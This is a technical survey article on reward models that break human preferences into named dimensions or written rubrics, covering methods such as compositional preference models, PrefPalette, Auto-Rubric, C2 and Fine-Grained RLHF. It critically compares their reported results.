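- readability and ease of understanding
- understanding the user's intent, context and individual preferences
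- avoiding bias, repetition and excessive length

For each dimension, a judge model reads the prompt and the output and gives a score from 1 to 10. Ten is always the best score, so a 10 for bias means "not biased at all". According to *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, a forum post about the method, the judge scores each dimension in a separate context window, without access to its other scores. Go and colleagues add the output's length as a 14th dimension.

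They then standardise the scores. For each dimension, they subtract the average score in the training data and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised score $\tilde{s}_k$. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels from the differences between the two outputs:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{14} w_k\,\big[\tilde{s}_k(x,y_1) - \tilde{s}_k(x,y_2)\big]\right).$$

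This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the reward. A penalty on large weights reduces the risk that the regression relies too much on any one dimension.

The earlier example shows what one label contributes. Answer A beat Answer B by 4 points on accuracy but lost by 4 on clarity and 6 on brevity. If the standard deviation is 2 on every dimension, the standardised differences are +2, −2 and −3. With all weights starting at zero, the model gives A a probability of 0.5. Suppose the person prefers A. One step of training changes each weight by the step size, times the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, times the difference. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are

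$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times (2, -2, -3) = (0.10,\ -0.10,\ -0.15).$$

The probability of preferring A rises to 0.70. But the weights for clarity and brevity are now negative, as if the person disliked both.

Other labels can correct this. Suppose the same person compares two equally accurate answers and chooses the one that scores 1 point higher on clarity and 2 points higher on brevity. The model gave that choice a probability of 0.40, so the next step raises the clarity weight to −0.04 and the brevity weight to −0.03. A few more such labels would make both weights positive. The method therefore needs pairs in which the scores on different dimensions don't always rise and fall together.

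### How well CPMs worked

Go and colleagues tested CPMs on two datasets of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts. The researchers built one CPM with GPT-3.5 as the judge and another with Flan-T5-XL, a small open model. For comparison, they fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL as a standard reward model that gives a single score.

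Go and colleagues used best-of-$n$ selection, in which a model writes $n$ outputs and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ tests the reward model harder, because the outputs are more likely to include a bad one that it overrates. None of the tests used reinforcement learning.

To test stability, the researchers trained two reward models of each kind on separate halves of the data, with 10,000 pairs in each half. One model picked the best of up to 256 outputs, and they checked whether the other gave that output a similar score. The two CPMs agreed much more closely than the two standard models, and about 500 training pairs were enough for stable agreement. This is partly because two CPMs with the same judge share all their dimension scores and differ only in 14 weights. They would also share any mistakes the judge made. CPMs also stayed closer than the standard model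 to reward models that other researchers had trained on larger datasets.

Go and colleagues then used those larger reward models as "gold" models, whose scores they treated as the truth. They had a gold model label the training pairs, trained CPMs and standard models on these labels, and checked whether the gold score kept rising as $n$ increased. The table gives the rank correlation between the trained model's average score and the gold model's across values of $n$. A correlation of 1 means the two always rose together.

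The table also shows how often an output chosen from 16 candidates beat a random candidate, with another language model, Claude 2, as the judge. The reward models used for these win rates were trained on the human labels.

| Reward model | Correlation with gold, HH-RLHF | Correlation with gold, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
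| CPM with Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The two Flan-T5 rows give the fairest comparison, because Go and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 version only up to $n = 16$. The CPM followed the gold score much better on both datasets. Its win rate was clearly higher on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP was smaller than the standard error of either result.

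Claude's instructions also favoured the CPMs somewhat. Claude had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which all correspond to dimensions on the CPM's list. A standard reward model might have learned other things that people valued and received no credit for them.

It is also unclear how much the splitting helped. With Flan-T5 as the judge, a CPM that used only the helpfulness score had a win rate of 0.707 on HH-RLHF. Asking a language model one general question therefore accounted for more than three-quarters of the improvement over the standard model. The win rate was 0.754 with the best six dimensions and 0.742 with all 14, both within about one standard error of the helpfulness result. Go and colleagues suggest that the standard model had too little data. A gold model, trained on more data and producing a single score, achieved 0.829 on HH-RLHF, slightly above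 the best CPM.

The fitted weights depended on the judge, even though the labels were the same. With GPT-3.5, helpfulness had the largest weight, at 0.246, and readability had 0.184. With Flan-T5, helpfulness had 0.037 and readability had −0.120. Helpfulness did well by itself with Flan-T5, so its low weight probably means that other scores contained much of the same information. A developer who read these weights as people's values would reach opposite conclusions about readability depending on the judge.

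### PrefPalette

A CPM uses the same weights for every user and prompt, but users of a joke forum and a history forum value different things. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the context. It uses 19 attributes: nine aspects of communication, such as formality, humor and empathy, and ten basic human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security and tradition.

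PrefPalette also replaces the prompted judge with small trained models. For the formality model, Li and colleagues had a large model, Llama 3 405B, rewrite Reddit comments at different levels of formality while keeping the meaning and other attributes the same. They already knew which version should be more formal, so the pairs needed no human labels. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss to score formality. This helps separate formality from length and politeness, which may accompany it in ordinary comments. The method depends on the large model changing only one attribute at a time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly check the learned attributes against human annotations.

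Instead of adding up 19 scores, PrefPalette combines the internal features of the 19 small models:

$$h = h_{(x,y)} + \sum_{a=1}^{19} \alpha_a h_a.$$

Here $h_{(x,y)}$ represents the post and the comment, $h_a$ comes from the model for attribute $a$, and the weights $\alpha_a$ are positive and sum to one. An attention mechanism computes the weights separately for each comment. During training, Li and colleagues drop the attribute term more and more often, so the finished model can work without it. The named attributes therefore guide training, but the final reward, unlike a CPM's, is not a weighted sum of named scores.

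Li and colleagues tested how well PrefPalette predicted which of two comments had received more net votes in 45 Reddit communities. It was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 84.0% for a version that added the 19 scores to the text and 83.7% for ValueScope, a reward model without attributes. The improvement over ValueScope, which was also trained on these votes, is 1.2 percentage points. The paper's headline improvement of 46.6% is relative to GPT-4o, which scored 57.9% and was not trained on them.

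Some communities benefited more, such as r/humor, where accuracy rose from 87.3% without attributes to 91.8% with the nine communication attributes. On comments posted later than the training data, PrefPalette's average accuracy fell to 69.3%, only slightly above ValueScope's 68.0%.

The attention weights look plausible. Verbosity mattered most in r/AskHistorians, where readers expect thorough answers, and sarcasm mattered most in r/MaliciousCompliance. But a positive weight shows only that an attribute matters, not whether people like it. To check the direction for verbosity, Li and colleagues measured its correlation with preferences, which was 0.12 in r/AskHistorians and −0.06 in r/HighQualityGifs. The signs make sense, but both correlations are weak.

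### Training robots on named dimensions

Recent work in robotics has gone beyond predicting choices and selecting outputs, and has used named dimensions to train policies.

In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a requested speed. They described three objectives in ordinary language: matching the speed, staying stable and moving smoothly. GPT-5-mini compared pairs of trajectories on each objective separately, and they trained a reward model with three heads on its choices. The overall reward was a weighted sum of the three scores.

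Separate questions seemed to produce better judgments. On 100 pairs, GPT-5-mini agreed with an expert's reward function 63% of the time when it gave one overall judgment. When it judged each objective with its own prompt, agreement with the matching part of that function was 88% on speed, 76% on stability and 98% on smoothness. The 63% is not directly comparable with these figures, because the overall judgment also required weighing the objectives against one another. When a single prompt asked for all three judgments, agreement was 67%, 67% and 98%. The separate prompts therefore helped with speed and stability, although Chen and colleagues also asked each separate question several times and took the majority answer.

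On flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles, the trained robots did about as well as robots trained on the expert's reward, and sometimes better. A method that used one overall preference failed to learn useful behaviour without help from a hand-written reward. MAPL's success also came partly from rewarding the change in score from one step to the next instead of the score itself. Performance fell substantially without this.

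Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, so MAPL supports naming the dimensions but isn't a test of whether labels can set their weights. On flat ground, they used weights of 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness. A small weight doesn't necessarily mean that a dimension is unimportant, since robots trained without the smoothness score made no progress, perhaps because its description also covered stumbling.

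Liu, Kong and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)*, do fit the weights to human preferences. A language model writes several reward functions for a task, each covering one aspect of it. The overall reward is their weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In the A/B example, this rule would stop a label for A from giving clarity a negative weight. The best fit to that one label would put all the weight on accuracy. But because no weight can be negative, the labels can no longer show that a reward function points in the wrong direction.

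The method then alternates between fitting the weights and updating the policy. Each update is meant to keep the policy near the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one reward without getting worse on another. Liu, Kong and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task. It came close to the success rate of an expert-designed reward on unlocking a door and opening a window, and did better on opening a cabinet. The results are learning curves that compare complete systems, so they don't show how much the fitted weights contributed.

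### From Weights to Words

Developers may not need to write the list themselves. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a language model propose the dimensions, and then let people's choices set the weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Select pairs of options from a domain, such as movies, including both similar and very different pairs.
2. Ask a language model for reasons to choose each option.
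3. Have the language model condense these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, with a description of each end of the scale.
4. Have it compare options on each dimension, and turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model.
5. Find the direction in a text-embedding model's features that best predicts each set of scores.

For movies, the dimensions included emotional depth, action intensity and humor. None of the steps uses people's choices, so the same dimensions can serve every user. Each person then makes a series of choices, and the method estimates their weights $w$ by minimising

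$$-\sum_{t} \log \sigma(w^{\top}u_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - \bar{w}\rVert^2.$$

The vector $u_t$ contains the differences between the chosen and rejected options on the named dimensions. The $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. The last term uses direct feedback. After a choice, the system can show the person what it has inferred, such as that they love emotional depth, and let them correct it. These corrections determine $\bar{w}$, and $\mu$ sets how strongly they count.

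Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing movies. Each person made 20 choices. For people who gave no feedback, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on movies.

The comparison with PCA is more informative than the one with random directions, which are easy to beat. With the same number of dimensions, the named dimensions predicted better than PCA on dilemmas and about equally well on movies. This is fairly good evidence that naming the dimensions need not reduce accuracy. But the PCA used features from a general embedding model, and Luo and colleagues had found that features from reward models worked better for their method.

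Feedback had mixed effects. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with using the named dimensions alone.

| Type of feedback | Moral dilemmas | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Choose a level from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

In all four cases, people preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their feedback, including the case where accuracy didn't improve. A description that people recognise as their own may not predict their choices any better.

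The results for language-model outputs are weaker. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and clarity, but these captured only 6% of the variation between outputs, compared with about 15% to 17% in the other domains. The dimensions also overlapped more. No participants tested them, so the experiments provide only indirect support for using the method to train chatbots.

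### Qualities missing from the list

The main objection to naming dimensions first is that the list may leave out something people care about. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), a robotics paper, warns that hand-written features can produce rewards that misrepresent a user's preferences or fail at the task.

Omitting a dimension can also distort the weights of the others. Suppose people like friendly answers, but friendliness isn't on the list. If friendly answers tend to be longer, the regression will give brevity too low a weight, or even a negative one. A policy trained on those weights might write longer answers without becoming any friendlier. Li and colleagues admit that their 19 attributes are not exhaustive, and they leave out factual correctness, for example.

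The 2021 robotics paper's solution is to learn an extra feature from the comparisons and add it to the list, which improves predictions. But the new feature has no name, so developers lose some of the transparency that made the approach attractive.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) instead search for missing dimensions automatically and name them. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and suggests features that distinguish it. The method then removes near-duplicates and features that appear in fewer than 5% of texts. It selects the remaining features that most help a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the original texts.

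They applied this to 1,000 preferred answers from each of the two datasets that Go and colleagues used. GPT-4 then scored answers on the new features, and a CPM learned the weights. The table compares these CPMs with one that used Go and colleagues' 14 dimensions. The win rate is again for best-of-$n$ selection against a random candidate, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Dimensions | HH-RLHF: choices predicted | HH-RLHF: win rate | SHP: choices predicted | SHP: win rate |
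|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by experts | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55.0% |

Automatic discovery can produce a list about as useful as an expert's. On SHP, 50 discovered features predicted choices better than the expert list, which suggests the experts had missed something. On HH-RLHF, even 50 features predicted choices slightly less well than the expert list. Adding features improved prediction on both datasets but didn't reliably help select better answers. On SHP, going from 14 features to 50 reduced the win rate from 68.5% to 55.0%. Bravansky and colleagues found that the most stable CPM on SHP used five features, and they suggest that larger sets fitted noise in the labels.

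Another limitation is that the search selects features that help reconstruct texts, and these aren't always the ones that matter to people. Dangerous medical advice might appear in only 1% of answers and still be the main reason people reject those answers. The 5% threshold would remove that feature before the labels could be used to weight it, so a developer would still need to add it by hand.

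## The view that a language model should write out the reasons behind each label

A list of dimensions meant for every prompt has to be general, but people's reasons are often specific. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RM-Bench, a benchmark of reward models. A user asked for an executive summary of a marketing agency's website. One answer was a single complete paragraph. The other had headings, numbered lists and much more detail, but broke off mid-sentence. The benchmark counts the paragraph as better. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, chose the longer answer when it judged without a rubric. It chose the paragraph when given two written criteria: a summary must not break off mid-sentence and must not contain headings or bullet points that nobody requested.

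Few experts would put either criterion on a general list. Supporters of this view would therefore have a language model write the criteria. The model reads the prompt, both answers and the preference label, then writes possible reasons for the choice. This requires no expert list or extra annotator ratings, and developers can read and edit the resulting rubric.

### From one label to a rubric

The methods differ in detail, but most follow four steps:

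1. Show a language model the two answers and the label, and ask for criteria that explain why the winner is better.
2. Give the criteria to a judge model without the label. If it picks the same answer as the person, keep them. Otherwise, revise or discard them.
3. Collect criteria from many pairs and merge the duplicates.
4. Use the remaining criteria to judge new outputs.

Suppose the person in the A/B example chose the accurate but long Answer A over the clear and short Answer B. A language model might propose "contains no factual mistakes" and "covers the topic thoroughly". Both criteria favour A, so they pass the check. "Is easy to follow" and "is brief" favour B, so each would fail on its own. A later merging step would combine "contains no factual mistakes" with a criterion from another pair, such as "all claims are correct".

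The result could omit qualities that influenced the person's choice or include ones that didn't. The person in the example gave some weight to clarity and brevity, but a rubric listing accuracy, clarity and brevity might fail the check, because a judge that only counted criteria would prefer B by two to one. Thoroughness passes the check even though it had no weight in the person's choice. The same person would choose B 40% of the time, and the model would then write reasons for that choice instead.

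### Four methods

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, used the fewest labels. Their method, Auto-Rubric, takes pairs in batches of ten and revises a failed rubric up to ten times. To remove duplicates, it turns each criterion into a list of numbers with an embedding model and looks for a set $R$ with a high coding rate:

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right).$$

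The columns of $E$ are the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The rate is higher when the criteria differ more. If the embeddings have length 1, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Auto-Rubric repeatedly adds the criterion that raises the rate most, and stops when new batches no longer help. After 70 pairs, it stopped with about 60 criteria and grouped them under five headings. The finished rubric is the same for every prompt, so it loses some of the specificity that motivated the approach.

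*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubrics specific to each prompt. Each rubric combines hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the prompt, with principles, such as sound reasoning. New prompts have no label to explain, so *OpenRubrics* uses the rubrics that pass the check to train a model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and trains a second model to compare answers using that rubric.

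CDRRM, the method of Liu, Yan and colleagues, adds a step before writing any criteria. A language model examines each answer separately and must quote the passages that support its assessment. It then turns the differences between the answers into a short rubric. In the website example, the quoted evidence would include the unfinished sentence. Their trained rubric writer receives the prompt and both answers, so its criteria may already favour one answer, and the judge may partly repeat that preference.

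In *C2*, a paper on bad rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first trained reward models that reason before giving a verdict, then added rubrics that the underlying language model had written for itself. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 55.0% to 52.8% with Tulu3-8B and rose slightly, from 74.7% to 75.6%, with Qwen3-8B.

To see why, they had GPT-5 rate rubrics for 300 pairs. Good rubrics raised the Tulu model's accuracy from 50.3% to 58.5%, and bad ones lowered it to 39.6%. This test is partly circular, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. It still shows that the reward model responded to the rubrics, and that a bad one could make it reject an answer it would otherwise have chosen.

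C2 uses the labels to find both kinds of rubric. For each pair, a language model writes 16 rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara then measure the judge's margin, which is the log of the probability it gives to the labelled winner minus the log of the probability it gives to the loser. If $m_0$ is the margin without a rubric and $m(r)$ is the margin with rubric $r$, then

$$r \text{ is helpful if } m(r) > \max(0, m_0), \qquad r \text{ is misleading if } m(r) < \min(0, m_0).$$

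Suppose the label favours A and the judge gives A a probability of 0.60 without a rubric, so $m_0$ is 0.41. A rubric about accuracy that raises this probability to 0.80 has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. A rubric about brevity that lowers the probability to 0.12 has a margin of −1.99 and is misleading, even if the person does value brevity. A rubric that lowers it only to 0.55 is neither helpful nor misleading.

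Two models are then trained on the most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair. One learns to write helpful rubrics, and the other learns to judge answers and to recognise misleading rubrics, which it ignores in its final verdict.

### How much the rubrics help

All four methods in this table use models built on Qwen3-8B, and so do the baselines except the one for OpenRubrics, which is built on the older Qwen2.5. The benchmarks differ, so the rows are not comparable. Auto-Rubric gives the size of the OpenRubrics training data as 35,700 pairs.

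| Method | Labelled pairs | Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 70 | Same judge without a rubric | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| OpenRubrics | 35,700 | Best reward model of similar size | 61.7% | 70.1% |
| CDRRM | 3,000 | Same judge without a rubric | 76.4% | 85.8% |
| C2 | 5,000 | Same model trained without rubrics | 74.7% | 78.5% |

Auto-Rubric's result is impressive for 70 pairs. Its judge scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.2% for a reward model that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-8B on 26 million pairs. But the judge scored 74.4% without any rubric, so most of its accuracy came from the language model. The checking and merging also added little with this judge. Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model infers principles from labels with less checking, averaged 84.5%. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge,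 Auto-Rubric's lead over this method grew to 2.7 points.

CDRRM has the largest gain in the table, but its baseline is unusually weak. On the original RewardBench, Liu, Yan and colleagues report 79.7% for Qwen3-8B without a rubric, while Kawabata and Sugawara report 89.1% for the same model and Xie and colleagues report 92.9%. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, CDRRM scores 90.4%, which is below Xie and colleagues' baseline. Differences in prompts or settings could explain the gap between baselines, but the gap makes it hard to know how much the rubrics contributed. A better-controlled comparison is with rubrics written in one step, without the quoted evidence, which averaged 79.0% compared with CDRRM's 85.8%.

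C2 seems to benefit from training on misleading rubrics. When Kawabata and Sugawara removed them, average accuracy on three benchmarks with Qwen3-8B fell from 83.5% to 80.7%, the largest drop of any change they tried. Giving the comparison model more computing time did not close the gap. But with Tulu3-8B, C2 averaged only 58.3%, while rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the ordinary reward model to 70.4%. A better rubric writer may therefore help a weak model more than a better filter would.

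These judges mostly read the whole rubric and return one verdict on a pair, but a split reward has to score each output on each criterion. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested both separate scoring and direct comparison on people's preferences between pieces of code. When a judge scored each answer separately on every criterion, the combined scores predicted 47.5% to 50.3% of choices, depending on how they were combined. When it compared the two answers criterion by criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%, 1.4 points better than a judge without criteria. A rubric that works well for comparing answers may therefore work poorly for scoring them separately.

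### Training policies on the criteria

The simplest way to train a policy with a rubric is to let the rubric-guided judge label new pairs and then train on those labels with DPO. Xie and colleagues did this with a model from the Qwen2.5 family. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, their policy beat a reference model in 54.2% of comparisons, slightly below the 55.1% for a policy trained with a conventional reward model. After a correction for style, their policy won 57.0% and the other policy 50.3%. Kawabata and Sugawara also got better policies from C2's labels than from those of a reward model without rubrics. In both cases, though, the criteria only helped to produce a label, and the policy never received a score for accuracy or clarity.

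Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, do score each criterion separately. Each prompt comes with a rubric written by people, and every criterion has a weight. A judge model decides whether an output meets each one, giving a grade $g_k$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}.$$

If accuracy has a weight of 6 and clarity and brevity each have a weight of 2, Answer A earns 0.6 for being accurate and Answer B earns 0.4 for being clear and brief.

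A fixed rubric can miss differences that appear only during training. For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might award 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers that mention it get the same reward, even if one adds irrelevant chemistry. Rezaei and colleagues therefore compare eight outputs from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. They use the language model o3-mini to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, they add about eight criteria per prompt and train the policy with GRPO.

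They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which the rubric omits. If $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{used}}$ are the policy gradients, the directions in which the true and actual rewards push the policy $\pi$, then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{used}}\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}}\rVert_1.$$

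The last term is the total size of the missing weights, so adding a missing criterion with the right weight reduces the possible error. Adding a criterion that nobody cares about can increase it.

The main baseline was the same training with the fixed, human-written rubrics. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's, the new criteria raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Comparing outputs helped, since criteria that o3-mini wrote after seeing one output at a time produced an uncorrected win rate of 48.1%.

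However, no person chose between the two outputs in each pair in this method. The new criteria therefore reflect the differences that o3-mini treated as important. The results support writing criteria from comparisons, but they don't show that a model can recover the reasons behind a human label.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from preference labels and applies the approach to image generation. A model that reads both text and images writes and checks criteria using as few as 100 labelled pairs, then combines them into one rubric for the whole task. One rubric had ten themes, including realistic lighting, plausible anatomy and legible text. During training, the policy generates two images for a prompt, and a judge compares them using the rubric. The winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser −0.1.

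Training the image generator FLUX.1-dev this way, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, raised its score from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects and attributes. Training with the same judge but no rubric raised it to 0.77, so the rubric accounts for 0.03 of the 0.14 improvement. The ten themes are also combined into a single win or loss, so an image with good lighting and bad anatomy receives no separate reward for either.

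### Keeping the mix of reasons steady

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses inferred reasons for a different purpose. In online preference learning, a policy repeatedly generates pairs of answers, labels them and trains on the result. If the labels favor one quality slightly too often, each round can strengthen that bias. For example, the answers might become more and more detailed while other qualities that people value become rarer.

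Kim and colleagues' method, Preference Feature Preservation (PFP), starts with 10,000 labelled pairs. GPT-4o reads each pair and its label and infers the likely reasons for the choice. Unlike the other methods in this section, PFP uses a fixed list of five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. GPT-4o selects one of five options for each dimension, such as clarity or conciseness for style. The researchers then train classifiers to predict these options from the prompt alone.

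The predictions may be skewed, so PFP adjusts them. For each dimension, it looks for new probabilities $q$ that stay as close as possible to the classifier's predictions while matching the original mix $P$ on average:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} q(x) = P.$$

Here $X$ is the set of new prompts. If clarity was the style option for 40% of the original pairs but the classifier predicts it for 60% of new prompts, the adjustment brings the average back to 40%. GPT-4o turns the selected options into instructions that the policy follows when writing its answers.

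After four rounds, PFP's policy won 15.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval with the length correction. Iterative DPO, a common online method that labels pairs with a separate reward model, reached 13.1%. SPA, the method PFP builds on, reached 14.2%. PFP's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 2,412 for SPA.

Kim and colleagues then varied how they chose the options. Random options gave a win rate of 11.6%, the classifier's predictions gave 12.5%, and predictions adjusted to keep the overall mix steady gave 15.2%. Most of the benefit came from the adjustment. Predicting options for each prompt helped only slightly by itself, and it did worse than random options on another benchmark, MT-Bench. PFP also cannot protect a quality that is missing from its list.

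### Explanations made up after the fact

A criterion can predict a choice without being the reason for it. As *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) points out, a final label doesn't reveal which aspects of the answers a person prioritised. A language model that already knows the winner can usually find something good to say about it. In the A/B example, "covers the topic thoroughly" is a believable but false explanation for choosing A. A judge could still use it to predict choices as long as thorough answers also tended to be accurate, but a policy trained on it might just write longer answers.

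The standard check is whether a judge using the rubric picks the labelled winner. This offers little protection because each pair has only two possible results, so a worthless rubric has a good chance of passing, and each revision gives it another chance. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* allows up to five revisions after the first attempt. If every check were an independent coin toss, only 1.6% of rubrics would fail all six, and the reported share is under 4%. The 87% pass rate on the first attempt is better evidence, but the same judges agreed with people on 54% to 77% of benchmark pairs without any rubric.

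The judge may not be following the criteria either. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on an image benchmark, where it agreed with people on 91.7% of pairs in their original order and 61.5% when the images were swapped. When Gemini used the rubric, the figures were 92.2% and 64.4%. Criteria about lighting or anatomy cannot explain verdicts that change with the order of the images. To address this, *CriterAlign* filters out criteria whose verdicts change when the answers swap places.

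Testing criteria on many pairs is stricter than testing each one on the pair that produced it. *PReMISE* (2026) keeps a criterion only if the chosen answer scores higher on it in a large enough share of pairs. Answers may often differ in length, but if the longer one wins only half the time, this test removes length as a criterion. Xie and colleagues measure, on new pairs, how often a criterion favours one answer, how often it then agrees with the label, and how much prediction accuracy falls without it. These tests can rule out useless criteria, but thoroughness would pass all three if thorough answers were usually also the accurate ones.

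RM-Bench partly addresses this problem. Its hard subset pairs a better answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more attractive style, so a criterion that rewards length or formatting should fail. CDRRM and C2 did well on RM-Bench, which suggests their rubrics capture more than style. But the benchmark can't separate two substantive reasons that usually occur together, such as accuracy and sound reasoning.

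Different rubrics can also predict the same labels. Liu, Yan and colleagues took rubrics from an earlier method, most with at least seven criteria, and deleted a few criteria at random. After they retrained the reward model, its accuracy differed from the 95.65% baseline by at most 0.42 percentage points. They call the factors that CDRRM identifies "causal", but accuracy can't establish that. If a judge does equally well without a criterion, its accuracy is no evidence that the criterion influenced the person who gave the label.

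Many of the labels didn't come from people. C2 and PFP use UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, and OpenRubrics takes some of its medical and scientific labels from reward models. Xie and colleagues tried both human labels and GPT-4's labels. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, rubrics from the human labels averaged 84.6% and rubrics from GPT-4's averaged 84.4%. The labels may have prompted the language model to write down general standards it had already learned, rather than what particular people wanted.

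The main experiments in these papers leave out two tests that would be more informative. One is to reverse the labels and repeat the procedure. If the model found passing rubrics for the wrong answers almost as often, passing would be very weak evidence for a rubric. The other is to change one quality at a time and ask the person again. If the person switched to Answer B after its mistakes were corrected without making it longer, accuracy was probably the reason for the original choice. If they still preferred A, thoroughness would be a more plausible reason.

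## The view that people should label the dimensions, and the view that one score is enough

The easiest way to find out why someone preferred an answer may be to ask them. In the A/B example, the person could say that they chose Answer A because it was accurate, and nobody would have to guess whether thoroughness also mattered. Some researchers have people label each dimension because they think an overall label contains too little information about the dimensions to be worth splitting. Others would keep a single overall reward because they think training doesn't need separate dimensions.

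### Marking errors where they occur

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for this approach with their method, Fine-Grained RLHF. They argue that one label for a long answer doesn't show which parts have which problems, so their annotators mark each error in the text and label its type.

In the main experiment, a small language model, T5-large, used Wikipedia passages to answer questions. Annotators looked for three kinds of error. Two people independently checked each of 300 examples, and the table shows how often they agreed that a piece of text contained an error.

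| Error category | Piece of text judged | Agreement | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 0.3 |

Wu and colleagues say that annotators agreed more on these errors than on overall comparisons, but some of that agreement is due to chance. About 75% of answers had missing information, so two people who randomly marked 75% of answers that way would agree 62.5% of the time.

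Each category has its own reward model. The models for irrelevant and incorrect text give +1 to a piece of text that seems free of errors and −1 to one that doesn't. The model for missing information gives the whole answer a score. The policy receives each reward at the end of the text it applies to:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j),$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Here $T_j^k$ is the position where piece $j$ ends for category $k$. Suppose an answer has two short, relevant sentences, and the first is false. The policy receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after the first sentence and 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 after the second, plus 0.3 times the completeness score.

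This labelling cost no more than ordinary comparisons. Marking and correcting the errors in one answer took an annotator about six minutes and cost $1.65 on average, as did comparing all six pairs among four answers to a question. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues trained another policy on overall preferences from the same annotators. People compared the two policies' answers to 200 questions. The fine-grained policy's answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and the rest were ties. They also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text. Training on overall preferences had made such text more common than it was before reinforcement learning.

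Overall, people preferred the fine-grained policy's answer for 61 questions and the other policy's for 49, a difference that chance could easily produce. The labels clearly improved the qualities that annotators had marked, but it is less certain that people liked the answers more.

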